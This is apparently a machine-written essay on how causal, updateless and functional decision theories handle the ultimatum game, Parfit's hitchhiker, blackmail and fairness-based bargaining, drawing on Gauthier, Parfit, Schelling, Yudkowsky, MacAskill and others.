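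The traveller's case is now a standard problem in decision theory, known as Parfit's hitchhiker. In the online account *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the ride costs $1,000, and a CDT agent dies in the desert. Suppose the traveller values his life at $1,000,000. If he pays once he is safely in town, he is left with the equivalent of $999,000. Had he been unable to commit himself, he would have had nothing. By Gauthier's test he should pay, and because he can foresee that he will, he can sincerely promise to.

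Suppose the Responder has threatened to reject anything below 5, and the Proposer offers 1. If she carries out the threat, she gets 0. If she had never made it, he would still have offered 1, and she would have accepted. Carrying out the threat would leave her worse off than never having made it, so the threat has proved foolish and she should accept the offer. The same would be true if he had offered 4, because rejecting any offer leaves her with nothing. Since she can foresee all this, she can't sincerely make the threat.

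Gauthier reaches the same conclusion about a farmer who threatens to let a shared lane fall into ruin if his neighbour stops helping to maintain it. The neighbour stops, and letting the lane go is now worse for the farmer than maintaining it alone, as he would have done without the threat. In general, Gauthier says, you learn that making a threat was a mistake when someone defies it, whereas you usually have every reason to think that a promise was worth making when someone calls on you to keep it.

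### Do promises and threats really differ?

One of Gauthier's own examples suggests that the important difference lies elsewhere. Your neighbour will help you only if you promise unconditionally to help in return. Helping each other has a 0.8 chance of being worth 8 to you and a 0.2 chance of being worth 0, while harvesting alone is worth 5. In advance, the promise is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, so you would like to make it. But if you are unlucky, keeping it leaves you with 0 when you could have had 5. By Gauthier's test you should then break it, and since you know you would, you can't sincerely make it. A promise to help only if you are lucky won't persuade your neighbour, who would expect 8 from that deal and gets 9 by working alone.

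This promise fails Gauthier's test for the same reason as the Responder's threat. Both are worth making in advance but require the agent to accept a loss once the gamble has failed. An ordinary promise passes because its maker has to keep it only after receiving what he wanted. The test therefore separates commitments that have benefited the agent from those that have not, and threats usually fail it because they usually have to be carried out only when they haven't worked.

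He softened the result by allowing agents to adopt policies that cover many cases. A firm might have a policy of retaliating against any competitor that cuts its prices. When one does, the firm should ask whether it is better off retaliating than if it had never adopted the policy. It may be, because the policy has deterred so many other competitors.

The same reasoning can support a Responder who plays a series of games against Proposers who know her policy. Suppose she plays ten games, receives eight offers of 5 dollars and two of 1 dollar, and rejects the two low offers. She ends with 40 dollars. Without the policy, she would have received ten offers of 1 dollar and ended with 10. Rejecting a low offer passes the test even in the last game, where an ordinary Responder in Kreps and Wilson's model would accept it. A success gains her 4 dollars and a failure costs her 1, so the policy passes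 if it fails no more than four times for each success.

Gauthier made an exception for *apocalyptic threats*, where carrying out a single failed threat would harm the agent more than her policy of making threats had ever benefited her. He held that a rational agent could not sincerely make such a threat, even if failure is so unlikely that the threat is a good bet. This was a large concession, because he had defended nuclear deterrence. He also suspected that no threats would be rational among fully rational people, because the rational response to a threatener may be a policy of resisting threats.

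Parfit attacks the idea that past benefits can justify a present loss. He imagines living on a desert island with someone who regularly tries to enslave him by threatening to explode a bomb. To stay free, he makes himself disposed to ignore threats, and this once saves his life. Then, in a careless moment, the other islander threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut. A rescue party has just landed, so Parfit will soon be free if he survives. On the view he attacks, he should apparently refuse and die, because his disposition has been good for him when past and future are counted together. Parfit thinks this absurd. The Responder in the tenth game could similarly argue that the 40 dollars she already has don't justify rejecting another dollar, since she keeps them either way.

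Parfit concedes that loyalty to a past commitment has some appeal when the commitment is a promise, but his argument, if sound, applies to promises too. Once the hitchhiker is in town, he has had his ride, and paying cannot help him get it. If only the effects of the present act count, he should keep his money, just as the Responder should take her dollar. Both should break their word on Parfit's view of rationality and keep it on Gauthier's 1984 view, and only the revised test treats the two cases differently.

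The policy defence does not justify rejection by a Responder who plays only once. She has no other games in which the policy could have earned her money, and Gauthier does not count better offers that she might have received but didn't. Suppose we do count them, and that Proposers recognise her plan to reject low offers nine times in ten and offer $5, but misjudge her once in ten and offer $1. Her plan is then worth 0.9 × $5 = $4.50, compared with $1 for accepting everything. If the hitchhiker's driver is equally perceptive, the plan to pay is worth 0.9 × $999,000 = $899,100. The plan not to pay is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000, because the hitchhiker gets a free ride whenever the driver misjudges him.

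Both plans have a cost in some cases and a larger benefit in others. The hitchhiker pays when his plan has worked and the Responder pays when hers has failed, but this difference doesn't affect whether either plan is worth adopting in advance. If the other side never made mistakes, the threat would even be the cheaper commitment, because the Responder would never have to carry it out, while the hitchhiker would still have to pay. Gauthier's test would still rule out her threat because of what she would do if it failed, even though it never would.

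We can assess legal rules in the same way. Finkelstein, in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, asks us to suppose that police catch more suspects under a rule that lets them use deadly force after a failed threat than under one that lets them only threaten it. Someone who judges the rule as a whole then has a reason to support the use of force, even if using it on a particular suspect would be hard to justify by itself.

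The objection to judging this way is that the Responder now knows more than she did. The $4.50 was an average that included offers of $5, and she can see that she hasn't received one. Gauthier revised his view because he thought a rational agent must take such news into account. He accepted that a rational agent will therefore sometimes be unable to make a threat that would have saved her from serious misfortune. He thought no theory can guarantee that an agent will do best as judged from every moment of her life. Supporters of UDT and FDT later chose to judge from the moment before the offer.

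Whoever chooses that moment must still avoid a mistake about what the other side would have expected. *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (Gibbard 1992) discusses it in reply to McClennen, who agrees that it is a mistake. Suppose two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. Each is sure that the other has worked out what a rational driver would do. One driver may then believe "if I am going to drive straight on, he expects it". The mistake is to infer that if she *were* to drive straight on, he *would have* expected it and swerved. If both drivers act as though they had chosen first and the other had watched, they crash. Resolute agents face the same danger when both sides can commit themselves.

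Gibbard compares this to a quiz in which he has won prizes of $58 and $67 and can collect them only by giving the correct total. He is good at arithmetic, so if he is going to answer $130, then $130 is probably right. But that gives him no reason to answer $130 just to get more money. Similarly, the Responder can't justify rejecting $1 by supposing that if she did, the Proposer would have offered $5, because he has already offered $1. She can only say that rejecting it is part of a plan that would have brought her $5 nine times in ten.

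## What changes when an agent chooses a policy instead of an act?

Gauthier and McClennen asked whether an agent who has adopted a good plan should stick to it when the time comes. This question doesn't arise in some later theories, because the agent makes only one choice. She picks the best rule for answering offers, and that rule determines her answer to the offer she receives. These theories are collectively called *logical decision theory* (LDT), and the best known are UDT and *functional decision theory* (FDT).

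Wei Dai described the first version of UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post from August 2009. He asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm with access to its own source code, S, and a string of data, X, representing all its memories and sensations. The algorithm has to choose an output, Y. For a Responder, X would include the offer, and Y would be "accept" or "reject".

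This version later became known as UDT1, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. It chooses an output only for the input it has received, which can go wrong when the best answer to one input depends on the answers to others. Suppose a Responder would accept 1 dollar and reject every other offer. A Proposer who knows this offers 1 dollar. If she changed only her response to an offer of 1 dollar, she would reject every offer and get nothing. If she changed only her response to an offer of 5 dollars, he would still offer 1. To get 5 dollars, she has to change both responses.

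Dai's revised version therefore chooses all the answers at once. As McAllister (2011) explains in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent considers every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs and calculates its expected utility:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

The sum is over every possible course of events E. U(E) is the value of E to the agent, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if she implements f. She finds the mapping f\* with the highest total, and when she receives the input X, she returns f\*(X). The sum doesn't depend on X, so she can do the calculation before the game and look up her answer afterwards.

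### The two rules side by side

Let x be the offer and V the money the Responder ends up with. As before, "do" means that we set something by hand and work out what would follow. The two rules are then:

CDT: find the act a with the highest E(V | do(a), x), and perform a.

Policy choice: find the policy f with the highest E(V | do(f)), and perform f(x).

Under CDT, the Responder compares x dollars for accepting with nothing for rejecting. To evaluate a policy, she takes each possible offer, multiplies the probability that she will receive it by what the policy would then earn her, and adds up the results:

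E(V | do(f)) = Σ P(x | do(f)) · u(x, f(x))

Here u(x, f(x)) is x if f(x) is "accept" and 0 if f(x) is "reject". If the Proposer knows her policy and offers the least she will accept, the sum gives the values we found earlier, 1 dollar for "accept everything" and 5 for "reject anything below 5". She adopts the second policy and rejects an offer of 1 if one arrives anyway.

Choosing a policy instead of an act changes two things, and the Responder needs both in order to reject a dollar. She does not *update* on the offer, meaning that she still gives weight to offers she now knows she didn't receive. She also treats the Proposer's prediction as varying with how she decides.

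Suppose she doesn't update, but believes that her policy makes no difference to the offer, which is equally likely to be $1 or $5. "Accept everything" is worth $3 on average and "reject anything below $5" only $2.50, so she accepts everything. Now suppose she believes that the prediction varies with how she decides, but she updates on the offer. Once she is certain that the offer is $1, accepting gets her $1 and rejecting gets her nothing, so she still accepts. An EDT agent also updates, so she accepts a $1 offer once she sees it.

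This gives an EDT agent a reason to avoid looking. In the earlier example with the sealed envelope, she expects $4.50. If the envelope were transparent, the Proposer would usually predict that she would accept any offer, and she would expect only $1.40. She would therefore pay up to $3.10 for a blindfold. Yudkowsky and Soares criticize EDT for this behaviour because they think a rational agent should never expect to lose by learning something. An FDT agent would insist on $5 with or without the blindfold, and would expect $4.50 either way.

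An updateless agent can still use any observation, because its policy can depend on what it sees. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has tasted both and prefers hummus. MacAskill argues that, judged by those earlier beliefs, this person should order avocado, which is absurd. Abram Demski, a defender of FDT, replied that the policy "order whichever you turn out to like" does better by the earlier beliefs than "order avocado". An updateless Responder also looks at the offer before she answers, but she chose the answer for its effect on the whole policy.

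Vladimir Nesov's *counterfactual mugging*, another puzzle from 2009, shows that a good policy can require an agent to give up money. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for money, say 1 dollar. If it lands heads, she gives the agent 9 dollars, provided she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Suppose the coin has landed tails. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, CDT and EDT agents now refuse, though beforehand they would have seen the value of agreeing to pay. The policy of paying is worth half of 9 dollars minus half of 1 dollar, or 4 dollars, so a UDT agent pays. *Another attempt to explain UDT* points out that learning the coin landed tails changes nothing for a UDT agent, who still gives both outcomes equal weight. The loss is due to bad luck rather than a mistake by the predictor, and a UDT agent accepts that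 it will happen half the time.

### How can an earlier prediction depend on a later decision?

Yudkowsky and Soares answer this by describing *subjunctive dependence*, which need not be causal. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world that both add 6288 and 1048 will both show 7336. No signal passes between them, but they compute the same function. If you suppose that the sum came out differently on one, you have to suppose that it came out differently on the other too. If both calculators are pink by coincidence, though, painting one green would tell you nothing about the colour of the other.

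A Proposer who predicts a Responder by working through her reasoning is like the second calculator, because the prediction and her choice come from the same computation. Under FDT, she chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs it or predicts it. In symbols, she replaces do(a) with do(FDT(x) = a), where FDT(x) is what her procedure outputs when the offer is x. After seeing an offer of 1, she considers what would happen if her procedure output "reject" for that offer. A Proposer who was good at predicting her would have foreseen the rejection and offered more, so she would probably not be facing an offer of 1. She prefers that outcome to accepting 1, so she rejects.

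This formula sets one output at a time, as UDT1 did. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version of FDT that chooses whole policies, but left it out of their paper to keep the exposition simple. As far as they can tell, choosing whole policies makes a difference only when several agents are involved. A Responder with ten answers to coordinate is in such a situation. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes FDT as a generalization of Dai's theory and mentions Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* among earlier related proposals.

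FDT has no general method for working out what would happen if a procedure gave a different output for the same input. The output is a matter of logic, so the question supposes something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a diagram showing what depends on what, and say that how to construct one may be the largest open problem for their theory. In the ultimatum game, one can fill this gap by stipulating how the Proposer responds to each policy.

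### What splits result when the theories meet?

Suppose each player knows the other's decision procedure and can work out what it will do.

If both follow CDT, the Proposer offers 1 and keeps 9, as we have seen.

If an LDT Proposer faces a CDT Responder, the split is the same. The smallest offer is 1 dollar, so no policy could bring him more than 9. He offers 1 dollar because he sees that she will accept it.

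A CDT Proposer does badly against an LDT Responder. He works out how she would answer each offer and picks the one that leaves him with the most money. She knows that he does this, so she looks for the policy that will bring her the most. She can't count on getting all 10 dollars, because he would get nothing whether he offered 10 or she rejected a lower offer. But if her policy is to reject anything below 9, he gets 1 dollar by offering 9 and nothing by offering less. He may think her policy senseless, but under CDT he treats it as a fact about the world, so he offers 9.

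If both bargainers follow LDT, each wants the other to adapt to her policy. An LDT agent acts as she would have committed herself to act, but this doesn't tell us whose commitment comes first. Neither UDT nor FDT by itself determines the split, so we leave this case until we consider what happens when both sides can commit.

| Proposer | Responder | Offer | Proposer gets | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
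| CDT | CDT | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| LDT | CDT | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| CDT | LDT | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| LDT | LDT | undetermined | undetermined | undetermined |

Against a CDT opponent, only the Responder gains by following LDT. The Proposer already gets as much as the rules allow, because he moves first and the Responder adapts to him. An LDT Responder makes him adapt to her instead, without a deposit or any other commitment device.

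### How good does the prediction have to be?

Few Proposers can know exactly what a Responder will accept. Suppose that with probability p the Proposer finds out the least she will accept and offers that amount. Otherwise he offers 1 dollar, whatever her policy is.

"Accept everything" earns her 1 dollar in either case. "Reject anything below 5" earns her 5 dollars with probability p and otherwise nothing, an average of 5p dollars. It is the better policy if p is greater than 1/5, so it can be better even when the prediction is quite poor. We found the same condition earlier for a threat that might fail.

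The policy "reject anything below 9" is worth 9p, which is more than the 5p from "reject anything below 5", however small p is. If p is 0.15, insisting on 5 is worth only 75 cents, less than the dollar she could get by accepting everything, while insisting on 9 is worth $1.35. A Responder who chose purely by this calculation would never settle on 5. The calculation ignores fairness, so any reason to ask for 5 instead of 9 has to come from elsewhere, for example from Proposers who would refuse a demand for 9.

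The threshold also depends on the offer she would turn down. Suppose that Proposers who don't track her policy offer 4 dollars instead of 1. By rejecting only offers below 4, she gets 4 dollars every time. Insisting on 5 is still worth 5p, so it now beats settling for 4 only if p is greater than 4/5. A Responder who holds out for an equal split therefore needs much better prediction when Proposers who don't track her policy are already fairly generous. All these policies either always or never reject a given offer, but a Responder could also reject some offers only part of the time.

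If p is zero, an updateless Responder accepts a dollar just as a CDT Responder does. A commenter on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* gives the example of a "5%-Bot", which always offers 5 per cent of the money. No policy could get more from it, so rejecting its offer gains nothing. If the Responder can recognise such a bot, her best policy is to accept its offer but reject low offers from Proposers who try to predict her.

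If she can't tell which Proposers predict her, she needs one rule for everyone, and p becomes the share who do. Suppose nine in ten are bots that always offer 1 dollar, and the tenth predicts her perfectly. Even insisting on 9 dollars then earns her only 90 cents on average, while accepting everything earns her 1 dollar. She therefore accepts everything, and the predictor offers her 1 dollar too. This assumes that the bots didn't become unresponsive in order to exploit her. If a Proposer turns himself into a bot because he expects her to give in, her policy may influence whether he does it.

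### A blackmailer who has made a mistake

Yudkowsky and Soares apply functional decision theory to a case in which a blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish the information unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She will start the program, which automatically sends the victim a letter, only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

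CDT and EDT agents pay once the blackmail letter arrives, so the blackmailer writes to them, just as the researcher with the virus deployed it against a CDT agent. If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, she never writes to an FDT agent, because it would refuse to pay.

Now suppose the blackmailer has a 0.0009 probability of wrongly predicting that someone who would refuse will pay. An FDT agent compares the policies of paying and refusing. If her policy is to pay, the blackmailer will always write to her, and she will always lose $1,000. If her policy is to refuse, the blackmailer will write to her only by mistake, so her expected loss is 0.0009 × $1,000,000, or $900. She therefore refuses, even with the letter in her hand and knowing that the program is running. If the probability of a mistake were above 0.001, refusing would cost her more than $1,000 on average, and she would pay.

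A Responder who rejects 1 dollar because p is above 1/5 reasons in the same way, but in the FDT agent's case a mistake costs $999,000 more than paying would have. When the FDT agent refuses, she knows that she is in one of the rare cases where her policy does badly. Critics of FDT think this shows that the theory is wrong.

### Does the agent knowingly throw money away?

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to Yudkowsky and Soares's paper with a version of the blackmail case in which the blackmailer demands only one dollar and the victim will be ruined if she doesn't pay. The blackmailer predicts very well but not perfectly, and nothing like this will ever happen again. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) refuses to pay, because people who refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz thinks this is insane: "You are being blackmailed.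 Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." Similarly, once the Proposer has offered 1, the Responder can't choose to be offered 5.

A commenter on Schwarz's post quotes one defender who says that Schwarz takes too much for granted. If a predictor has to consider what you would do on receiving a threat, the "you" who receives it may exist only in the prediction. In that case, your decision to refuse helps to ensure that nobody ever makes the threat. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. But he admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

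MacAskill tries to provide such a premise with a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. When an agent knows for certain what situation she is in and what each act will bring her, she should choose the act that brings her the most. A Responder who rejects a dollar violates this principle, because she knows she would get $1 by accepting and will get nothing by rejecting. MacAskill's own example is more extreme. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that you would take the right one. If she had predicted that you would take the left one, she would have put nothing in either box. She makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion times, so FDT recommends taking the left box, with the bomb in it.

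Demski replies that the agent who takes the bomb is like a gambler who has lost a bet with excellent odds. Knowing how the dice fell doesn't show that the bet was bad. As the problem is stated, people who would take the left box almost never find a bomb there, and almost always save $100. Demski thinks we should ask how agents come to be in a situation before we judge what they do in it. In the ultimatum game, this means asking why the Proposer offered $1. If he had a good chance of detecting the Responder's policy, she made a reasonable bet and lost.

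A critic can answer that the gambler cannot take back his bet once the dice have fallen, whereas the Responder can still take the dollar. The analogy supports her adopting the policy, which few people dispute. Gauthier and Parfit disagreed about whether she should follow it once the offer has been made.

Demski also describes the disagreement in terms of game trees. He says that, for a single player, UDT amounts to choosing the best strategy for the whole tree without requiring it to be best in every subgame. Selten imposed that requirement to rule out empty threats. An LDT Responder's threat to reject $1 also fails Selten's test, but it isn't empty, because she will carry it out.

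### Which agents end up richer?

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that its followers do better. Schwarz replies that this depends on how we measure success. If we compare two Responders who have both received an offer of 1 dollar, the one who follows CDT does better. The one who follows FDT does better only if we also count how each theory affects the offers its followers receive.

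Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to count this if the question is what kind of agent an engineer should build. But the answer then depends on the agent's environment. If somebody gave bad options to all FDT agents and good options to everyone else, the engineer should avoid FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares consider such cases unfair because agents are punished for how they decide rather than for what they do. They have no exact definition of a fair problem, however, and Schwarz and MacAskill doubt that one can be found without assuming that FDT is right.

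Schwarz also describes a CDT agent with enough pride that she might prefer public disgrace to paying a blackmailer, so blackmailers would leave her alone too. A CDT Responder with a similar dislike of unfair offers could get 5 dollars, so her success would be no argument for LDT. Defenders of LDT can reply that this changes the problem, which was how an agent who wants only money should pursue it. Schwarz concedes that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime if they followed FDT, but he doesn't think this makes FDT's advice correct.

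The meaning of "selfish" matters too. A commenter on MacAskill's post considers a predictor who simulates the agent in the situation she will face. Suppose a Proposer does this, and the simulated Responder sees an offer of 1. If she rejects it, the real Responder will get 5 dollars and the simulation will get nothing. UDT evaluates the whole course of events, so it gives the real Responder's money the same weight whichever of the two is deciding. But a Responder might care only about the person she now is. If she knows she might be a simulation, she can reason that her answer affects her own payoff only if she is real, in which case she should take the dollar. The commenter thinks humans may well have such values, and doesn't know how to show that they are mistaken.

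### When does a prediction count?

For FDT, it also matters how the Proposer arrives at his prediction. MacAskill points out that a predictor may only need to know that Scots tend to decide one way and English people another, without modeling anyone's reasoning. If a Proposer offers more to Scots because they usually reject low offers, one particular Scot's decision procedure seems to have no influence on what he offers her. An FDT Responder would then accept 1 dollar, as a CDT Responder would.

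Demski accepts that FDT may give this answer in some cases. In others, he thinks the dependence could be weak. For example, a tenth of Scots, including the Responder, might decide as they do because of a fairy tale they heard as children. If she supposes that she decides differently, she should suppose that the others in that tenth do too, but this may not be enough to change the Proposer's prediction. In our example, p would then be small, and if it is below 1/9, no demand of 9 dollars or less is worthwhile.

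MacAskill's deeper worry is that there may be no fact about whether two physical processes run the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly where ours would not. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means what it means to us, but the same function, written differently, if it means the opposite. The calculator's physical workings don't settle which meaning is right. In the same way, he argues, there may be no fact about whether a Proposer has modelled the Responder's procedure, and so no fact about what FDT recommends to the Responder.

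Demski calls MacAskill's objection a big challenge, but he thinks other theories face versions of it. A CDT agent also needs to know what depends on what, and CDT takes the causal structure of a problem as given. The objection is less troublesome for UDT in a simple bargaining game, where we can specify the probability of each offer under each policy. Real Responders have to estimate those probabilities, and it is hard to see how they could without deciding which kinds of dependence count.

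MacAskill prefers to apply CDT to everything we might evaluate, including acts, rules and characters. He would say that the best kind of person refuses to give in to blackmail, if other people can tell what kind of person she is, but that giving in is still the right act when a threat arrives. Lewis and Parfit had already reached much the same position. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) is more sympathetic to LDT but moves closer to its critics' view. It presents the reason to follow one's policy as something like cooperation with one's past self, which it treats as separate from decision theory, and argues that people who find LDT's advice absurd will find it easier to accept on these terms.

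A Responder who adopts MacAskill's view still faces the problem from the toxin puzzle. She thinks it is right to accept 1 dollar and expects to do what she thinks is right, so she can't sincerely intend to reject it. To get 5 dollars, she has to become someone who will do what she considers a mistake, before the Proposer predicts her response. An LDT Responder doesn't have to change herself, because she believes that rejecting the dollar is right.

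## How harshly should unfair offers be punished?

A Responder who rejects every offer below her fair share loses a lot over small disagreements. Suppose the players can divide $10 to the cent, and she thinks her fair share is $5.00 while the Proposer sincerely thinks it is $4.99. He offers $4.99, she rejects it, and they lose the whole $10 because they disagreed by one cent. But if she accepted any offer to avoid this, a Proposer who knew it would offer her as little as possible. A commenter on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* suggests leaving some room for real partners, whose idea of fairness may differ slightly from one's own. The Responder can reject low offers only some of the time, and more often the lower they are.

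### Rejecting just often enough

*Probabilistic rejection* means rejecting an unfair offer just often enough that the Proposer gains nothing by making it. To find out how often that is, let S be the total, F the Responder's fair share, x an offer below F, and a the probability that she accepts x. A Proposer who offers F keeps S − F. If he offers x instead, he keeps S − x with probability a and otherwise gets nothing, so he expects a(S − x). He gains nothing by offering x as long as

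a(S − x) ≤ S − F, or a ≤ (S − F)/(S − x).

The responder accepts an unfair offer slightly less often than would make the proposer indifferent between that offer and the fair one. If they are splitting $10 and the fair share is $5, the limit for an offer of $4 is a 5/6 chance of acceptance. If she accepts it 83 per cent of the time, he expects 0.83 × $6 = $4.98, 2 cents less than he would keep by offering $5.

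The table gives the limits for each unfair offer. The true figures are all slightly lower.

| Offer | She accepts | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 |
| 3 | 71% | $5.00 | $2.14 |
| 2 | 62% | $5.00 | $1.25 |
| 1 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 |

The Proposer's expected payoff is about the same in every row, so the Responder takes almost all of the loss from rejected deals. She still does better than with a fixed threshold of 5, which would give both players nothing in all four rows.

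*Probabilistic Negotiation*, an online essay, quotes a passage from a novel by Yudkowsky in which children learn this rule. In the essay's version, for 10 dollars, the margin should widen as the offer falls, so that the Proposer expects a little less from an offer of 3 than from an offer of 4. The children's teachers insist that the rule is not about hitting back harder at people who make worse offers, since a low offer may be an honest mistake. The Responder rejects an offer of 1 more often than an offer of 4 only because the Proposer would gain more if she accepted it.

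Schelling had already worked out the smallest effective threat of this kind. Let X be the threatened party's loss if the threat is carried out, divided by his gain if he defies it and it isn't. The threat deters him if the probability of carrying it out is greater than 1/(1 + X). A Proposer who offers $4 instead of $5 gains $1 if the Responder accepts and loses $5 if she rejects. X is therefore 5, so she has to reject with probability greater than 1/6, or accept with probability less than 5/6.

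Schelling argued for using the smallest effective threat because any threat can fail, however large it is. The threatener may have misjudged the other side, or the message may not have got through. He showed that, given this risk, a threat to do something with a probability below one can be worth making when a threat to do it for certain is not.

For example, suppose that in the ultimatum game a share p of Proposers adjust to the Responder's policy and offer her 5, and the rest offer 4 whatever she does. We found earlier that always rejecting 4 beats always accepting it only if p is greater than 4/5. With probabilistic rejection she expects 5p + 3.33(1 − p), which is more than 4 if p is greater than 2/5. If the unresponsive Proposers offer 1 instead of 4, p must be greater than 1/5 for certain rejection to beat acceptance, and greater than 1/10 for probabilistic rejection to do so.

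A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* objects that using a die to decide whether to reject an offer gives optimistic Proposers an excuse to try their luck. A Proposer who thinks the Responder will accept $4 nine times in ten expects $5.40 from offering it, whereas he would have no such hope against a fixed threshold. Schelling's analysis allows for this. If people differ in how much risk deters them, as burglars presumably do, a higher probability of punishment deters more of them, and the smallest threat that deters the typical opponent may no longer be the best.

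### When both sides are sincere

Suppose the Responder sincerely believes that her fair share is 6 dollars, while the Proposer sincerely believes that it is 5. He offers 5, and under her rule she accepts with a probability just under (10 − 6)/(10 − 5), or 80 per cent. Each of them gets 5 dollars if she accepts, so each expects about 4 dollars on average.

If she had agreed with him, she would have got 5. If he had agreed with her, he would have offered 6 and kept 4, which is what he expects now. Neither gains from a self-serving idea of fairness, so neither has a reason to fake one.

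The idea goes back to Yudkowsky's (2013) *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, which uses the example of four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma between agents who know each other's source code. In each round, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over the four rounds, the agents get (12, 12) if both always cooperate and (8, 8) if both always defect.

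Suppose you regard (12, 12) as fair, and another agent offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one if you cooperate in all four. The result would be (9, 14). Yudkowsky thinks you should obviously refuse, even though you would get 8 instead of 9. Otherwise every agent who could read your code would offer you only this bargain.

But the other agent may honestly believe that the fair result is (11, 13). If you accepted that, you would give others a reason to slant their ideas of fairness in their own favour. Yudkowsky's new suggestion was that you could safely accept something like (10, 11). The other agent then gets 11 instead of the 12 you consider fair, so it is a point worse off than if it had shared your idea of fairness. It can accept for the same reason, because you get 10 instead of the 11 it considers fair. Both of you do better than with (8, 8).

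His general principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than they would in the bargain you consider fair. An agent could prepare a list of concessions, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), with each step less fair to the agent and worse for the other side. If both agents prepare such lists and neither has a wildly skewed idea of fairness, they should be able to meet somewhere in the middle.

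The ultimatum game has no outcomes like (10, 11), since the players either divide the full 10 dollars or get nothing, but a player can produce intermediate payoffs on average by rolling a die to decide whether to accept. One commenter on the post proposed accepting (11, 13) with a probability of 80 per cent and otherwise defecting throughout. The other agent would then expect 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, which is what you consider fair for it, and you would expect 10.4.

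### Is any penalty necessary?

Stuart Armstrong proposed a gentler arrangement in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. Each side receives what the *other* side thinks it is due. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, you would get 11 and the other agent 12, so both would do better than with (10, 11). In the dispute between 5 and 6, the Responder would get 5 dollars and the Proposer 4, so only 1 dollar would be lost.

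Your idea of fairness affects only the other side's payoff under this arrangement, so you neither gain nor lose by exaggerating it. If the Responder raised her claim from 6 to 9, she would still get 5 dollars, while the Proposer's share would fall from 4 to 1. Another commenter imagines "pirates", who maximise their own gain and, when two outcomes are equally good for them, choose the one that is worse for the other side. A pirate would claim as much as possible. Even someone who wasn't a pirate could threaten to raise her claim unless the Proposer lowered his, and Armstrong acknowledged that his arrangement leaves room for blackmail once the parties start to negotiate.

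If each additional dollar of unfairness leaves the claimant even slightly worse off, pirates have a reason to claim less. But when both sides are sincere, the penalty only destroys value. The commenter who introduced the pirates concluded that agents who understood each other's decision-making perfectly could let the penalty shrink towards zero and end up close to Armstrong's arrangement. Agents who know less about each other need a larger penalty.

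In *Cooperative Oracles*, Garrabrant (2017) turned the idea into a procedure for any number of players. Each player has a *fair set*, which contains all the outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited. It may include outcomes in which the player exploits others. The procedure keeps the outcomes that are in every player's fair set and chooses one that is *Pareto optimal* among them, meaning that no other remaining outcome is better for somebody and worse for nobody.

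For this to work, the fair sets must share at least one outcome. Garrabrant guarantees this by restricting what can count as a fair set. For each possible outcome, there must be a nonempty, convex set of the player's own strategies, possibly random ones, that the player would find acceptable given what everyone is doing. The map from outcomes to these sets must also have a closed graph, which is a kind of continuity condition. The fair set then consists of the outcomes in which the player is using an acceptable strategy. With this restriction, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem shows that at least one outcome is in every player's fair set. The restriction also requires each player to have some response that leaves it unexploited, whatever the others do.

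In one of Garrabrant's examples, two players would get 1 each if both always cooperated. But each thinks it should have to cooperate only 90 per cent of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other player 0.8. Each therefore allows the other at most 0.8, minus a penalty of a tenth of the amount by which its own payoff falls short of 1.1. If both players get u, then at the limit u = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u), and u is about 0.77. Without the penalty each would get 0.8, as in Armstrong's arrangement. The disagreement therefore lowers each player's payoff by 0.2, and the penalty lowers it by only about another 0.03.

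The procedure doesn't always settle on one outcome. In another of Garrabrant's examples, the first player thinks any outcome is fair as long as he himself cooperates, and the second objects only to getting less than the first. The second player can then cooperate with any probability, and every such outcome is Pareto optimal, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice.

### Resisting a demand for nine dollars

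The formula for probabilistic rejection does not require F to be reasonable, and how to choose F is a separate question. If the Responder sets F at 9, she accepts an offer of 8 just under half the time and an offer of 5 just under a fifth of the time. In both cases the Proposer expects slightly less than the 1 dollar he would keep by offering 9. If he takes her policy as given and maximizes his expected payoff, he offers 9.

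To resist an unfair demand, the proposer needs a rule of his own. Suppose he thinks $5 is fair but faces a machine that rejects anything below $9. If he offers $9 with probability q and otherwise makes an offer the machine will reject, the machine gets 9q dollars on average. This is less than $5 as long as q is below 5/9. In Yudkowsky's example, he offers $9 half the time and $1 the rest of the time, so the machine gets $4.50 on average. Its builder would have done better with a machine that rejected only offers below $5.

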